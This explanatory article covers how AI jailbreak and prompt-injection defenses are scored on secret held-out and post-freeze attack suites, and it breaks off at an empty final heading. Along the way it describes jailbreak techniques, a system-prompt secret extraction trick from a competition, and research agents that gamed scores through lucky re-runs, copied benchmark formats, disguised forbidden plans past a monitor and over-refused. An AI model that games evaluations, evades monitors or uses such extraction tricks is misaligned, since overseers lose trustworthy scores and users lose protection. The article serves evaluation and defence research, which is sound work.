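# Secret held-out attacks and what repeated scoring reveals about them

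## Testing a defense on attacks its builder has not seen

Secret held-out attacks are attacks on an AI system that evaluators use only to score a defense and keep hidden from its builder. A defense is a model, filter or training method meant to make attacks fail. Most of the attacks discussed here are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw a harmful answer from a language model trained to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or adding a string of odd characters. An evaluator gathers such prompts into an attack suite, runs the suite against the defense and counts how many succeed.

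The practice comes from machine learning, where researchers set aside part of their data as a holdout that the builder never trains on. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first case to Woody Bledsoe, who had handwriting samples from 50 people on punch cards. He trained a character recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, so memorising the handwriting it was trained on would not have helped the program pass the test.

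The builder of a defense can now be an AI agent. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent reads earlier work, proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sends it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator returns scores, which go on a leaderboard that five agents share. The agent repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours. Other defenses improve themselves, such as the jailbreak detector in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which assembles its own knowledge base and refines itself from feedback. It detected 93.9% of attacks in a test with three target models and more than ten attack families (groups of attacks that share one method).

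A defense-building agent of this kind tries to raise the score, and making the system harder to attack is only one way to do that.

### What the score counts

A jailbreak filter is a classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the language model and either blocks it or lets it pass. For example, an evaluator might score a filter on 1,000 hidden prompts, of which 500 are benign and 500 are attacks, 50 from each of ten families. The score is accuracy, the share of prompts the filter classifies correctly.

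Two kinds of error lower the score. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work despite the defense, and the false refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that the filter blocks. If 50 of the 500 attacks get past the filter (10%) and it blocks 20 of the 500 benign prompts (4%), it makes 930 right decisions out of 1,000 and scores 93%. A filter that blocks everything scores 50%, and so does one that blocks nothing. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters, count an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the filter and the model behind it gives a harmful answer. They call the share of attacks that pass the filter, whatever the model answers, the pass guardrail rate. The example counts every attack that passes as a success, which overstates the harm when the model would have refused.

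The test should include benign prompts because a filter can catch every harmful prompt simply by blocking everything. A filter that rarely blocks benign prompts can still miss most harmful ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that one community-made filter passed 99.4% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5% of harmful ones.

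A filter can also do well on both counts and still protect poorly if it has learned the test suite rather than how to recognize attacks in general. Young tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts, most of them from published collections and 145 newly written. Many of the new prompts placed the harmful request in a plausible business or research context. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts, but its accuracy on the published ones was just 56.2%. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct) on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts new to the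 detector, its F1 was zero, meaning it caught no attacks.

Neither result proves memorisation. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and points out that the gap could come equally from the change of style or from test prompts in the training data. The 57-point fall is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error on the 145 prompts is about 8 points. The score on familiar attacks was a poor predictor of the score on unfamiliar ones, yet defenses are still usually tested on familiar attacks. For example, the survey *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares defenses on nine jailbreak attacks.

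Some attacks search for a working input by following the model's gradient, which indicates how each small change to the input would alter the output. A defense can defeat these attacks by making the gradient useless to them, even though the working inputs still exist. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defenses they examined from one leading conference relied on it.

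### Why one score on a fresh holdout is trustworthy

The quantity an evaluator wants is the population score: the accuracy the filter would have on unlimited fresh prompts from the same source, in the same mix. The 1,000 hidden prompts give an estimate of it. On each prompt the filter is right or wrong, which counts as 1 or 0, and the score S is the average of those 1,000 values. Suppose the evaluator drew the prompts independently of one another, and somebody had fixed the filter beforehand. Lucky and unlucky draws then largely cancel, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far S can stray from the population score p:

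P(|S − p| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of prompts and ε is the size of the error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence. With n = 1,000, that margin is ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points. A filter that scores 93% therefore has a population score between 88.7% and 97.3%.

The prompts need not be equally hard. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the inequality in a form that lets each value have its own mean, so it covers a fixed mix of benign prompts and ten attack families. Independence matters more, and fifty rewordings of one role-play prompt are not fifty independent draws. Estimates are also much looser for smaller groups. The same formula gives a margin of error of 6.1 points for the 500 attacks alone and 19 points for a single family of 50.

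The calculation does not depend on how the builder made the filter. Whether the filter memorised every jailbreak on the internet or consists of three keywords, its score will be near its population score because the filter is independent of the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues make this point about predictors in general in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*.

Now suppose the evaluator scores 1,000 filters, all fixed in advance, on the same prompts. A 5% risk of a misleading score for each filter could leave some 50 of them outside their margins, and the highest-scoring filter is a likely candidate, since luck helped raise its score. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so for T filters the right-hand side becomes 2T · exp(−2nε²). With T = 1,000, the margin is √(ln 40,000 / 2,000) ≈ 0.073, or 7.3 points, and it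 covers all the filters at once, including the highest-scoring one. That is three points wider than the margin for a single filter. With a million filters, the margin would be 9.4 points.

Choosing the best of many results still has a real effect. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents' best result is biased upward because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. Their benchmarks average about 200 test items. For 150 methods fixed in advance and scored right or wrong on 200 items, the margin of error is nearly 15 points.

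### The step that fails

These calculations no longer apply once a defense-building agent makes its second submission. Suppose the agent adds a worthless rule that reverses the filter's decision on 20 of the hidden prompts. Across the population, the rule corrects decisions exactly as often as it spoils them, but on these 20 prompts it will still come out ahead about 41% of the time by luck. The agent keeps the rule only when the score rises, and in those cases the rule appears to add 0.4 points on average, although its true contribution is zero. The agent then builds the next rule on this one and selects it in the same way.

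Shirali (2022), in *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process*, identifies the step in the derivation that fails. Once earlier scores are used to produce a classifier, the classifier is a function of all the test items. Its right-or-wrong values on those items are then no longer independent of one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The union bound still holds, as it does for any events, but the guarantee for each single filter, which the union bound was adding up, is lost.

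*Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows how to repair the argument by counting every filter the agent could have submitted, and how much this widens the margin of error. Accuracy on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so an agent whose next move depends only on the scores so far has 1,001 possible second filters and about a million possible third ones. The list of possible filters is fixed before anyone draws the prompts, so the union bound covers it. In the running example, the margin is 7.3 points after two submissions, the same as for a thousand filters fixed in advance. It grows to 18 points after ten submissions and 59 after a hundred, which is more than the gap between blocking everything and a perfect score. These margins are upper limits on the error. An agent that revises in good faith may stay far below them, but someone who sets out to exploit the scores can make the error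 much larger.

The straightforward remedy is to test each revision on a new holdout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies this to agents that modify themselves. The evaluator freezes each candidate update before drawing the sample used to test it. Once a sample's result has been used to change a candidate, that sample no longer counts as fresh for the changed version. Hoeffding's inequality then holds for every test. The drawback is that the number of test items grows in proportion to the number of submissions, as Dwork and colleagues note. Testing a thousand versions of the filter, each on its own 1,000 prompts, would take half a million unseen attacks.

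### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Research on attacks and research in statistics both bear on this problem, but they use the word "adaptive" differently. In work on attacks, an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. Athalye and colleagues use the word this way when they examine defenses that claim robustness to "adaptive, white-box attacks", where white-box means that the attacker has full access to the model. Tailored attack is a clearer name. In statistics, an analysis is adaptive when the analyst chooses the next question based on earlier answers. Here the question is a submission to the evaluator, so the matching name is adaptive query.

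Tailored attacks lower a defense's score because the attacker learns about the defense, while adaptive queries raise it because the builder learns about the test. An evaluation can involve one without the other. A suite of old public jailbreaks contains no tailored attacks, however often an agent queries it, and a red team that writes attacks against a finished filter and tests it once allows no adaptive queries.

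### What a high score assumes

A high score on a hidden suite is good evidence of a robust defense only if the agent did not know the attacks, the scores did not reveal them, and the attacks resemble what a real attacker would do.

Hiding the test prompts does not ensure that the kind of attack is new to the defense's builder. Chen and colleagues hid every test item from their agents but told them which benchmarks the score came from and let them search the web. An agent that has read about a family of attacks can prepare for it without seeing the 50 examples in the holdout.

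The second premise fails gradually as the evaluator reports more scores. Reporting one score doesn't reduce the test's reliability, but reporting a hundred may reduce it a lot, even though the evaluator has kept every prompt secret and disclosed only accuracies.

The third lies outside the statistics. A holdout supports conclusions about more data from the same source, and a population score is an average over that source, but attackers do not sample from it. Wang and colleagues define the attacker's aim as finding the prompt with the highest chance of a harmful answer, so the quantity that matters for a determined attacker is a maximum, while the attack success rate is a mean. Suppose the filter in the example blocks every attack from nine families, none from the tenth, and no benign prompts. Its score of 95% may match the population score exactly, but an attacker who tries all ten methods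 will still get through with the tenth.

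## Keeping the attack suite secret from the agent

An evaluator can hide any of four things from the agent: the individual attacks, the families they belong to, the scoring rule, or the existence of a hidden test. Each kind of secrecy blocks a different shortcut but still leaves something for the agent to guess.

### What the evaluator can hide

Hiding the individual attacks prevents the agent from memorising them. An agent that had the 500 attacks of the running example could score 100% with a filter that blocks only those 500 strings. Without them, an agent that knows the suite contains role-play prompts can still write thousands of its own and train a filter on them. That filter may catch role-play prompts in general, or only those phrased like the ones in one published collection. If the suite is taken from that collection, either kind of filter gets the same score.

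Hiding the attack families stops the agent from targeting each one by name. The agent can still guess them, because research on jailbreaks is public and a language model's training data probably includes much of it. An agent that prepares for every well-known family will have prepared for the hidden ones too, if the evaluator took them from the same literature.

The scoring rule determines whether an attack counts as successful. A crude grader might count any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, and an agent that knew this could train a model to apologise and then comply. Hiding the rule blocks tricks that depend on such details. The agent can still guess that refusing scores well, since every jailbreak test rewards it.

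An agent that does not know about a hidden test has no reason to search the machine for its files. But holdouts are standard in machine learning, so a capable agent may assume there is one. Telling the agent about the test may even help, because an agent that expects a second test on unfamiliar attacks has a reason to look for methods that work broadly.

### How Anthropic hid its benchmarks

In Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study, the agents knew which benchmarks (standard sets of test items) counted toward their score but never saw the items. Their briefing also included the target model's current result on each benchmark, a hint about what would improve it, and the scoring rule.

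The named jailbreak benchmarks were HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench. Their attacks disguise harmful requests with a string of odd characters, a role-play persona or a change of wording. The study also covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, such as a web page. The named prompt injection benchmarks were Open Prompt Injection and two parts of Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game.

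The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that resists 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to full resistance. The agent's score is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each named benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, so the agent cannot succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

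For each kind of bad behavior, Chen and colleagues also held out one whole benchmark whose name the agents never learned. It had to test the same underlying weakness as the named benchmarks, but with material from a different domain or with new scenarios. For jailbreaks they used StrongREJECT, which added an unfamiliar attack family and a different kind of grader. For prompt injection they used InjecAgent, where the model uses tools. Some held-out benchmarks were much closer to the named ones. The one for power seeking, for example, consisted of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing.

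It is less clear whether the agents knew that this benchmark existed. According to the study's main text, the briefing never mentions it, but the template in the appendix includes a note that a separate held-out benchmark will re-test the result. Most likely, the agents knew about the re-test but not which benchmark it would use.

Two technical measures protected the held-out data. The files belonged to a separate user account that only the evaluator could read, so the operating system would refuse an agent that tried to open them. The agents also submitted trained models instead of predictions, which they would have needed the test inputs to make. The evaluator ran the tests itself and returned only the overall score, a score for each named benchmark, and a pass or fail on general ability. It returned nothing about the held-out benchmark.

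As a further safeguard, a monitor that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 read the code of every method before training and rejected any that used benchmark data. File permissions could not have kept that data from the agents, because the named benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web.

### What the held-out benchmarks showed

The best methods closed 67% of the gap on the named jailbreak benchmarks and 79% on the named prompt-injection benchmarks. On the held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten kinds of bad behavior, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. If training were as likely to do harm as good, all ten would improve only about one time in a thousand. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and the study shows the sizes of the held-out gains only in a plot, without exact figures.

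The researchers then ran Petri, an audit in which one language model writes new scenarios, carries out the attacks and scores the worst behavior it provokes from 1 (safe) to 10. Petri writes its scenarios after the tested model has finished training, so they are close to post-freeze attacks. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

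But a method from the middle of the prompt-injection leaderboard already reached 2.5. For deception, the middling method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, which is within the margin of error. In both cases the agents kept raising their scores on the named benchmarks long after their audit results had stopped improving much. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each behavior and do not claim to know why. The small models may already have been near the safest behavior they could reach, or there may have been nothing more to learn from the named benchmarks.

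The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to choose a method for the audit and for trials on larger models, which weakens it as a test. They took the top three methods on the leaderboard and kept the one with the best held-out score. Because that score is the highest of three noisy results, it tends to be too high. The statistical effect is small. For 200 items scored right or wrong, the margin of error grows from 9.6 points for one method fixed in advance to 10.9 points for three. But the researchers then applied the chosen method to larger models and reported results on the same benchmark, so those results are not independent evidence that the method works on unseen attacks. They acknowledge the problem and treat Petri, which they did not use for any choice, as the real test. The result of ten out of ten is unaffected, because it concerns the methods that ranked first on the named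 benchmarks.

### Overfitting to a benchmark nobody can see

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent which never sees test examples "cannot overfit a benchmark". Their own follow-up experiments show that it can.

In one of them, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with Open Prompt Injection as the only scored benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two parts of Tensor Trust, which did not count toward the score, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model became easier to attack on the second. The agents had seen no test items from any of these benchmarks. Their method worked against one benchmark's style of attack, and no one could have told this from a general improvement by looking at the score alone.

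The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out prompt injection benchmark in the main experiment, according to a chart in the longer version of the study. An evaluator who relied on InjecAgent alone would have concluded that the method generalizes well, although it failed against both parts of Tensor Trust. InjecAgent may resemble Open Prompt Injection more closely than Tensor Trust does. A single benchmark, even one that stays secret, can therefore fail to show that a defense is narrow.

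The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, which trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team scored on one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers also tested each team's winner on three measures that the team had not optimized. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one measure rising and two falling. This average gives no sign of a broad gain, though it mixes resistance to attacks with over-refusal, because one of the three measures is the share of harmless prompts that the model still answers.

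These runs also show how agents respond to a scoring rule they can predict. Refusing more is the easiest way to resist jailbreaks, so the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless prompts. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted submission was exactly at the over-refusal limit. The highest-scoring submission overall exceeded that limit and scored more than twice as high.

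In the main experiment, where three jailbreak benchmarks counted toward the score, the winning method did improve performance on the unseen StrongREJECT benchmark. The items were equally secret in both experiments, so the variety of attacks the agents had to beat seems to have mattered more for generalization than secrecy.

### Attempts to cheat

Research agents had already shown a tendency to cheat in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study of April 2026, so Chen and colleagues had a second monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, after each run. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to see whether random variation would give it a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent disguised a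 forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one of these categories.

Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run. None of the confirmed attempts involved reading the held-out files, so the isolation appears to have worked. Secrecy does not protect against re-runs, which exploit noise in the scores and require no knowledge of the test. It also does little against format-copying, because an agent can learn a public benchmark's format from papers and imitate it without seeing any scored items.

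The researchers point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more determined to get a high score might hide its reasoning as well as its plans. The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitor could find.

### Secrets from a short list

A program can also become tailored to its test without any intention to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied this in code for graphics chips (GPUs), scored on speed. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each tried to speed up programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model rewrote the program and the evaluator measured it under a few known configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it was faster. After 10 to 15 rounds, the evaluator ran the final program once under a configuration not used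 in the search.

Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster under the known configurations, 16 failed to do so under the held-out one. Gallego traced nine of these failures to code tuned to the known configurations, three to strategies that suited only the known data, two to wrong answers on a code path the search had never run, and two to hardware that was already at its limit. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in every known configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast routine that ran only when d was 2, which made the program 8.14 times as fast as the original. In the held-out configuration, d was 3, and the program ran 10% slower than the original.

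The instructions for that task forbade hardcoding configuration values. The program did not break this rule, because it read the value of d at runtime before comparing it with 2. A rule against tailoring is hard to word tightly enough, which is a reason to test on something the agent does not know.

Three of the task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake, so Gallego ran those tasks again with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without. Four of the nine final programs from the runs with the disclosure contained code written specifically for the held-out configuration. When the same models repeated those four tasks without the disclosure, none of the final programs contained such code.

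However, a fifth such program appeared only after the disclosure was removed. GPT-5.5 wrote special code for a range of data sizes in a signature scheme, including the hidden size of 32 bytes. The model didn't need a leak to include that size, because it is the standard choice in a well-known published design.

The effect on the scores is less clear than the effect on the code. Seven of nine programs passed the held-out test with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. On one task, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it. Gallego takes this as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure. But on the same task, the other two models' programs failed with the disclosure and passed without it. With one run for each combination, chance could explain any of these changes.

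The lesson about guessing also has a mathematical form. Suppose a program can single out at most L configurations by name, and no configuration has a probability above μ of being drawn for the test. Gallego proves that

expected inflation ≤ 2σL · √(μ/N)

Inflation is the amount by which the measured score exceeds the population score, N is the number of test configurations, and σ is the most a program can change its result on a configuration by singling it out. If the evaluator draws problem sizes from about 100,000 possible values, μ is about 0.00001. With L = 128 and N = 2,048, the inflation is then at most 1.8% of σ. If the evaluator instead picks from a few standard values, μ is large and the program can have special code for each one. Two hidden problem sizes, 192 and 1,536, caught tailored programs because the models had prepared for powers of two.

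### From GPU code to attacks

The warning about short lists also applies to attack suites. Published jailbreak families are few enough for an agent to list, and the agents in Anthropic's study began by surveying the literature. A hidden family taken from that literature is therefore about as easy to guess as a standard data size in cryptography.

The reassuring half of the result applies less well to jailbreak filters. The bound covers programs that single out individual values, whereas a jailbreak filter usually responds to features that many prompts share, such as odd characters or a request to play a part. Gallego notes that the bound does not cover code that responds to ranges or statistical properties. In one GPU task, the held-out test changed only how evenly the input data was spread, and a gain of 6.87 times fell to 1.02 times, even though the program contained no check for any configuration.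 A filter that has adapted to the typical length or vocabulary of known jailbreaks could fail in the same way, no matter how many families the evaluator had to choose from.

Preparing for every item on a list is also less suspect in a defense than in a benchmark program. In another GPU task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of three announced sizes, tuned all three equally, and kept its gain on the hidden size. Likewise, a filter that stops every known jailbreak family is a better filter. But the evaluator makes a mistake by treating success on a guessable family as evidence about families nobody has thought of.

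Gallego used one type of chip and mostly one run per task and model, so the 30% failure rate is weak evidence about other settings. The classification of causes is also uncertain. A language model assigned the labels, and a second model that didn't see those labels agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The mechanism is better established than the rate, since anyone can read the tailored code.

### Leaving out one attack family

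An evaluator who has only known attacks can still simulate an unknown family with a leave-one-family-out test. The builder trains the defense on nine of the ten families, and the evaluator scores it on the tenth. They repeat this with each family left out in turn, and the average score shows how well the training method handles a family missing from its data.

Some defenses now score almost perfectly on such tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives it. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from excluded families, with no false alarms.

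AdvGuard checks each query by itself and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing cluster of linked queries. When a cluster becomes unusually large, a small neural network checks whether its structure looks like an attack.

The four attack families in the paper's main evaluation produce their queries differently. One paraphrases, one optimizes the wording mathematically, one uses a trained agent and one makes random changes to existing prompts. But in this evaluation all four have the same goal and involve many attempts at it. If the excluded family leaves the same kind of cluster as the other three, the detector has already been exposed to the signal it needs. Nayan and colleagues note that repeated attacks need not consist of similar queries. An attacker who extracted the prompt through a series of unrelated-looking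 questions would be a much better test of whether AdvGuard handles something new.

The scores also suggest that leaving a family out did not make the task harder. In the main evaluation, which mixed attacks with harmless traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks. This is only weak evidence, because the two tests may differ in other ways. In general, if a defense does equally well with and without a family in its training data, that could mean either that the defense is very general or that the family was not very different from the others.

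An attack family can still influence a defense after it is removed from the training data. A pretrained model inside the filter may have been trained on descriptions of the family. The person or agent who designed the filter may have known about it and chosen features that suit it. If an agent revises its design after seeing the leave-one-family-out scores, every family has influenced the result, so none is still hidden.

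Anthropic's single-benchmark experiments amount to a harsher version of this test, since the agents optimized against one benchmark and faced several others. Almost none of the gains on jailbreaks carried over, and the winning method for prompt injection made a large gain on only one of three unseen benchmarks. The defenses and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison with AdvGuard, but the contrast suggests that a near-perfect score reflects the similarity of the attack families as much as the strength of the defense. An evaluator can make the test harder by grouping families based on why they work and holding out a whole group, such as every attack that relies on strings of odd characters.

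### Is this security through obscurity?

Security engineers distrust systems that are safe only while their design stays secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A secret attack suite may seem to break this rule.

However, the rule applies to the defense, not to the test used to score it. An evaluator can hide the attack suite while the builder publishes the filter's code and weights. The suite is kept secret, like exam questions, so that the score stays informative. A leak does not weaken the filter, but it makes the filter's next score less meaningful. A filter that works only because attackers do not know its list of blocked words does rely on security through obscurity, and this is a flaw even if the filter scores high on a secret suite. Publishing the defense helps expose such weaknesses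 because attackers can then tailor their attacks to it.

Part of the objection still stands, because outsiders cannot check a secret suite for mislabelled prompts, near-duplicates or a poor choice of families and have to trust the evaluator. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before using it, and the public could not repeat even that check on a fully secret suite. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting an independent reviewer see the suite and by publishing it once it is retired. Publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) of the suite beforehand would also prove that nobody had swapped the attacks after seeing the results.

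The attack suite also has to stay secret for as long as it is in use. Private evaluation data can leak, as it did in an incident in July 2026. This is one reason to write the attacks only after the defense is frozen, since they can't leak before they are written.

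## Writing the attacks after the defense is frozen

Hiding an attack suite and writing it late are separate precautions. Suppose an evaluator writes 500 attacks in January, hides them, and uses them in June to score a filter that an agent built that spring. The June score is only meaningful if nobody has copied the file, guessed its contents, or inferred them from earlier scores. The evaluator could instead write the attacks after the defense is frozen, meaning its code and weights can no longer change. Attacks written at this stage are called post-freeze attacks.

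Writing the attacks after the defense is frozen prevents leaks and gives the attacker a chance to study the defense first. The resulting attacks are not necessarily original, since a new prompt can still belong to an existing family of attacks.

### Blind and tailored attacks

Some post-freeze attacks are blind, meaning that their writers did not study the defense. Blind attacks measure how well a defense handles new attacks not aimed at it, such as the jailbreaks that will circulate next month. An evaluator can run the same blind attacks against many defenses and compare the scores. Tailored attacks measure how well a defense holds up against someone trying to break that particular defense.

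Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from studying its target. Their AI attackers try to manipulate a language model that is working on a task, for instance by planting a forged reviewer score in an author's reply to reviewers. An attacker gets up to 15 attempts, and the model starts each one with no memory of the others. In three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the model's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that record won none of 36. The researchers also replayed successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on other models.

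Attacks tailored to one defense are therefore a weak test of another. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks that beat robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. An evaluator who tests a strong defense with attacks collected from weak ones will probably overrate it.

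Attacks tailored to a defense can also do worse than attacks developed without it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) tested eight defenses for Google's Gemini 2.0 with three automated attack methods. Each method searched for working attacks on both the undefended model and the defended one. The tailored search did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and method, and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that an effect like gradient masking explains the eight worse results. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack and count whichever does more damage.

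### A final attack as test data

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defined a tailored, or adaptive, attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which defines what the attacker knows and can do. They tried such attacks on nine defenses for image classifiers and defeated six completely and a seventh partly.

A final adaptive attack has been compared to evaluating a model on its test data. Both come at the end and judge finished work, but the statistical comparison is weaker. Hoeffding's inequality applies to random draws from a source, whereas a tailored attack is the best that one attacker could find, and no similar formula predicts what the next attacker will find.

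### Why the order of moves matters

The made-up success rates below show how an attacker who moves second can reverse a ranking.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attacker chooses after seeing the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense 1 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Defense 2 | 40% | 35% | 40% |

An evaluator whose fixed suite contains only attack A would choose defense 1, because A succeeds 5% of the time against it and 40% of the time against defense 2. An attacker who moves second sees the defense first, then uses attack B against defense 1 or attack A against defense 2. Defense 1 then fails 90% of the time and defense 2 fails 40% of the time, so defense 2 is the better choice.

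Adding B to the suite helps, but the result then depends on the mix. Defense 1 still looks better if attack A makes up more than about 61% of the suite. With equal shares, the suite ranks the defenses correctly, but the average success rate against defense 1 is only 47.5%. An attacker who moves second can choose the most successful attack, B, and would succeed about twice as often.

Real attackers can also try several attacks on the same request. Athalye and colleagues recommend checking, for each test item, whether any of the attacks succeeds. In the example, an attacker who tries both A and B would beat defense 1 at least 90% of the time. The same attacker would beat defense 2 between 40% and 75% of the time, depending on how often A and B succeed on the same requests.

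An agent that builds defenses and receives scores only for attack A will move toward designs like defense 1. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) describes a competition on models that analyze bank transactions, in which human competitors seem to have done something similar. The defenses stopped improving in the last month, apparently because they already resisted the baseline attack. They did much worse against stronger attacks.

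### Antivirus tests on later malware

Antivirus testers used blind post-freeze attacks long before anyone built jailbreak filters. *Retrospective testing*, an early paper by Andreas Marx of the testing organization AV-Test, explains the need for them. It reports that marketers claimed their scanners could detect up to 95% of new viruses without an update, but small tests suggested that 15% to 55% was more realistic for most scanners.

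AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2015) froze 12 products as they were on March 3, 2015, and exposed them to 1,463 malicious files that first appeared shortly afterwards. Protection rates ranged from 47% to 99%. The previous year's test, *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), exposed 13 products to 1,200 later files, and they scored between 57% and 98%. Scores are comparable within a year because all products faced the same files, but less so between years because the malware changed. Some malware authors may also have tried their files on popular products first, in which case the attacks were not entirely blind.

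The testers also counted false alarms, which correspond to a jailbreak filter's false refusals. In 2015 ESET's product blocked 86% of the malware with one false alarm, while Avast's blocked 67% with 77 false alarms.

Many antivirus products consult the vendor's servers about unfamiliar files. AV-Comparatives cut this connection during its test, because the vendors could have blacklisted most of the new files before the test was over. Critics objected that this left out a real part of the product, but the testers dismissed the objection as a "marketing excuse". Cutting the connection was necessary to keep the defense frozen, but a customer with an internet connection gets more protection than the test measures. Similarly, if an AI company updates its filter within hours of a new jailbreak, a test of the frozen filter would measure the protection users have before the update arrives.

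Virus Bulletin's *11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification* (2009) describes a test that uses four sets of malware, one from each of the three weeks before the vendors submitted their products and one from the week after. An evaluator of jailbreak filters could do the same with newly published attacks. A sharp fall in the score from the week before the freeze to the week after would suggest that the filter relies on having seen the attacks.

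### Competitions with a defense phase and an attack phase

Competitions can supply tailored attacks. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest precedent, a contest held at the 2024 SaTML machine learning security conference. Each defending team had to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its system prompt. The team could add instructions to the prompt, a Python filter and a filter that used a language model. The organizers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defenses after checking that the chatbots still answered ordinary questions.

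Teams had to name the final version of their defense before the attack phase began, and the defenses did not change after that. In a reconnaissance stage, attackers could chat freely with each defense while it guarded a random secret. In the scored stage, each defense guarded a fixed secret, attackers lost points for every chat, and a team had ten guesses per defense.

The attackers used what they learned during reconnaissance. The winning defenses put fake secrets in the prompt as decoys. One team extracted the fakes, noticed that they never changed, and told the chatbot to ignore them until it revealed the real one. Some filters scrambled capital letters, so the same team asked for each character on its own line, labeled as a digit, a lowercase letter or an uppercase letter. A suite written beforehand could not have included an instruction to ignore those particular decoys.

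Attackers broke all 44 defenses at least once, although they obtained a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 recorded chats. An average over chats would have made the defenses look strong. The contest was a limited test because it covered one narrow task and the organizers changed several rules while it was running.

In some attack-and-defense contests, attackers must submit their final attacks before they can study the final defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest with three optional development rounds and a final round that alone determined the winners. Because the organizers collected each round's submissions by a deadline and then ran them, attackers could learn from earlier rounds but not from the final defenses.

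### Running a post-freeze test

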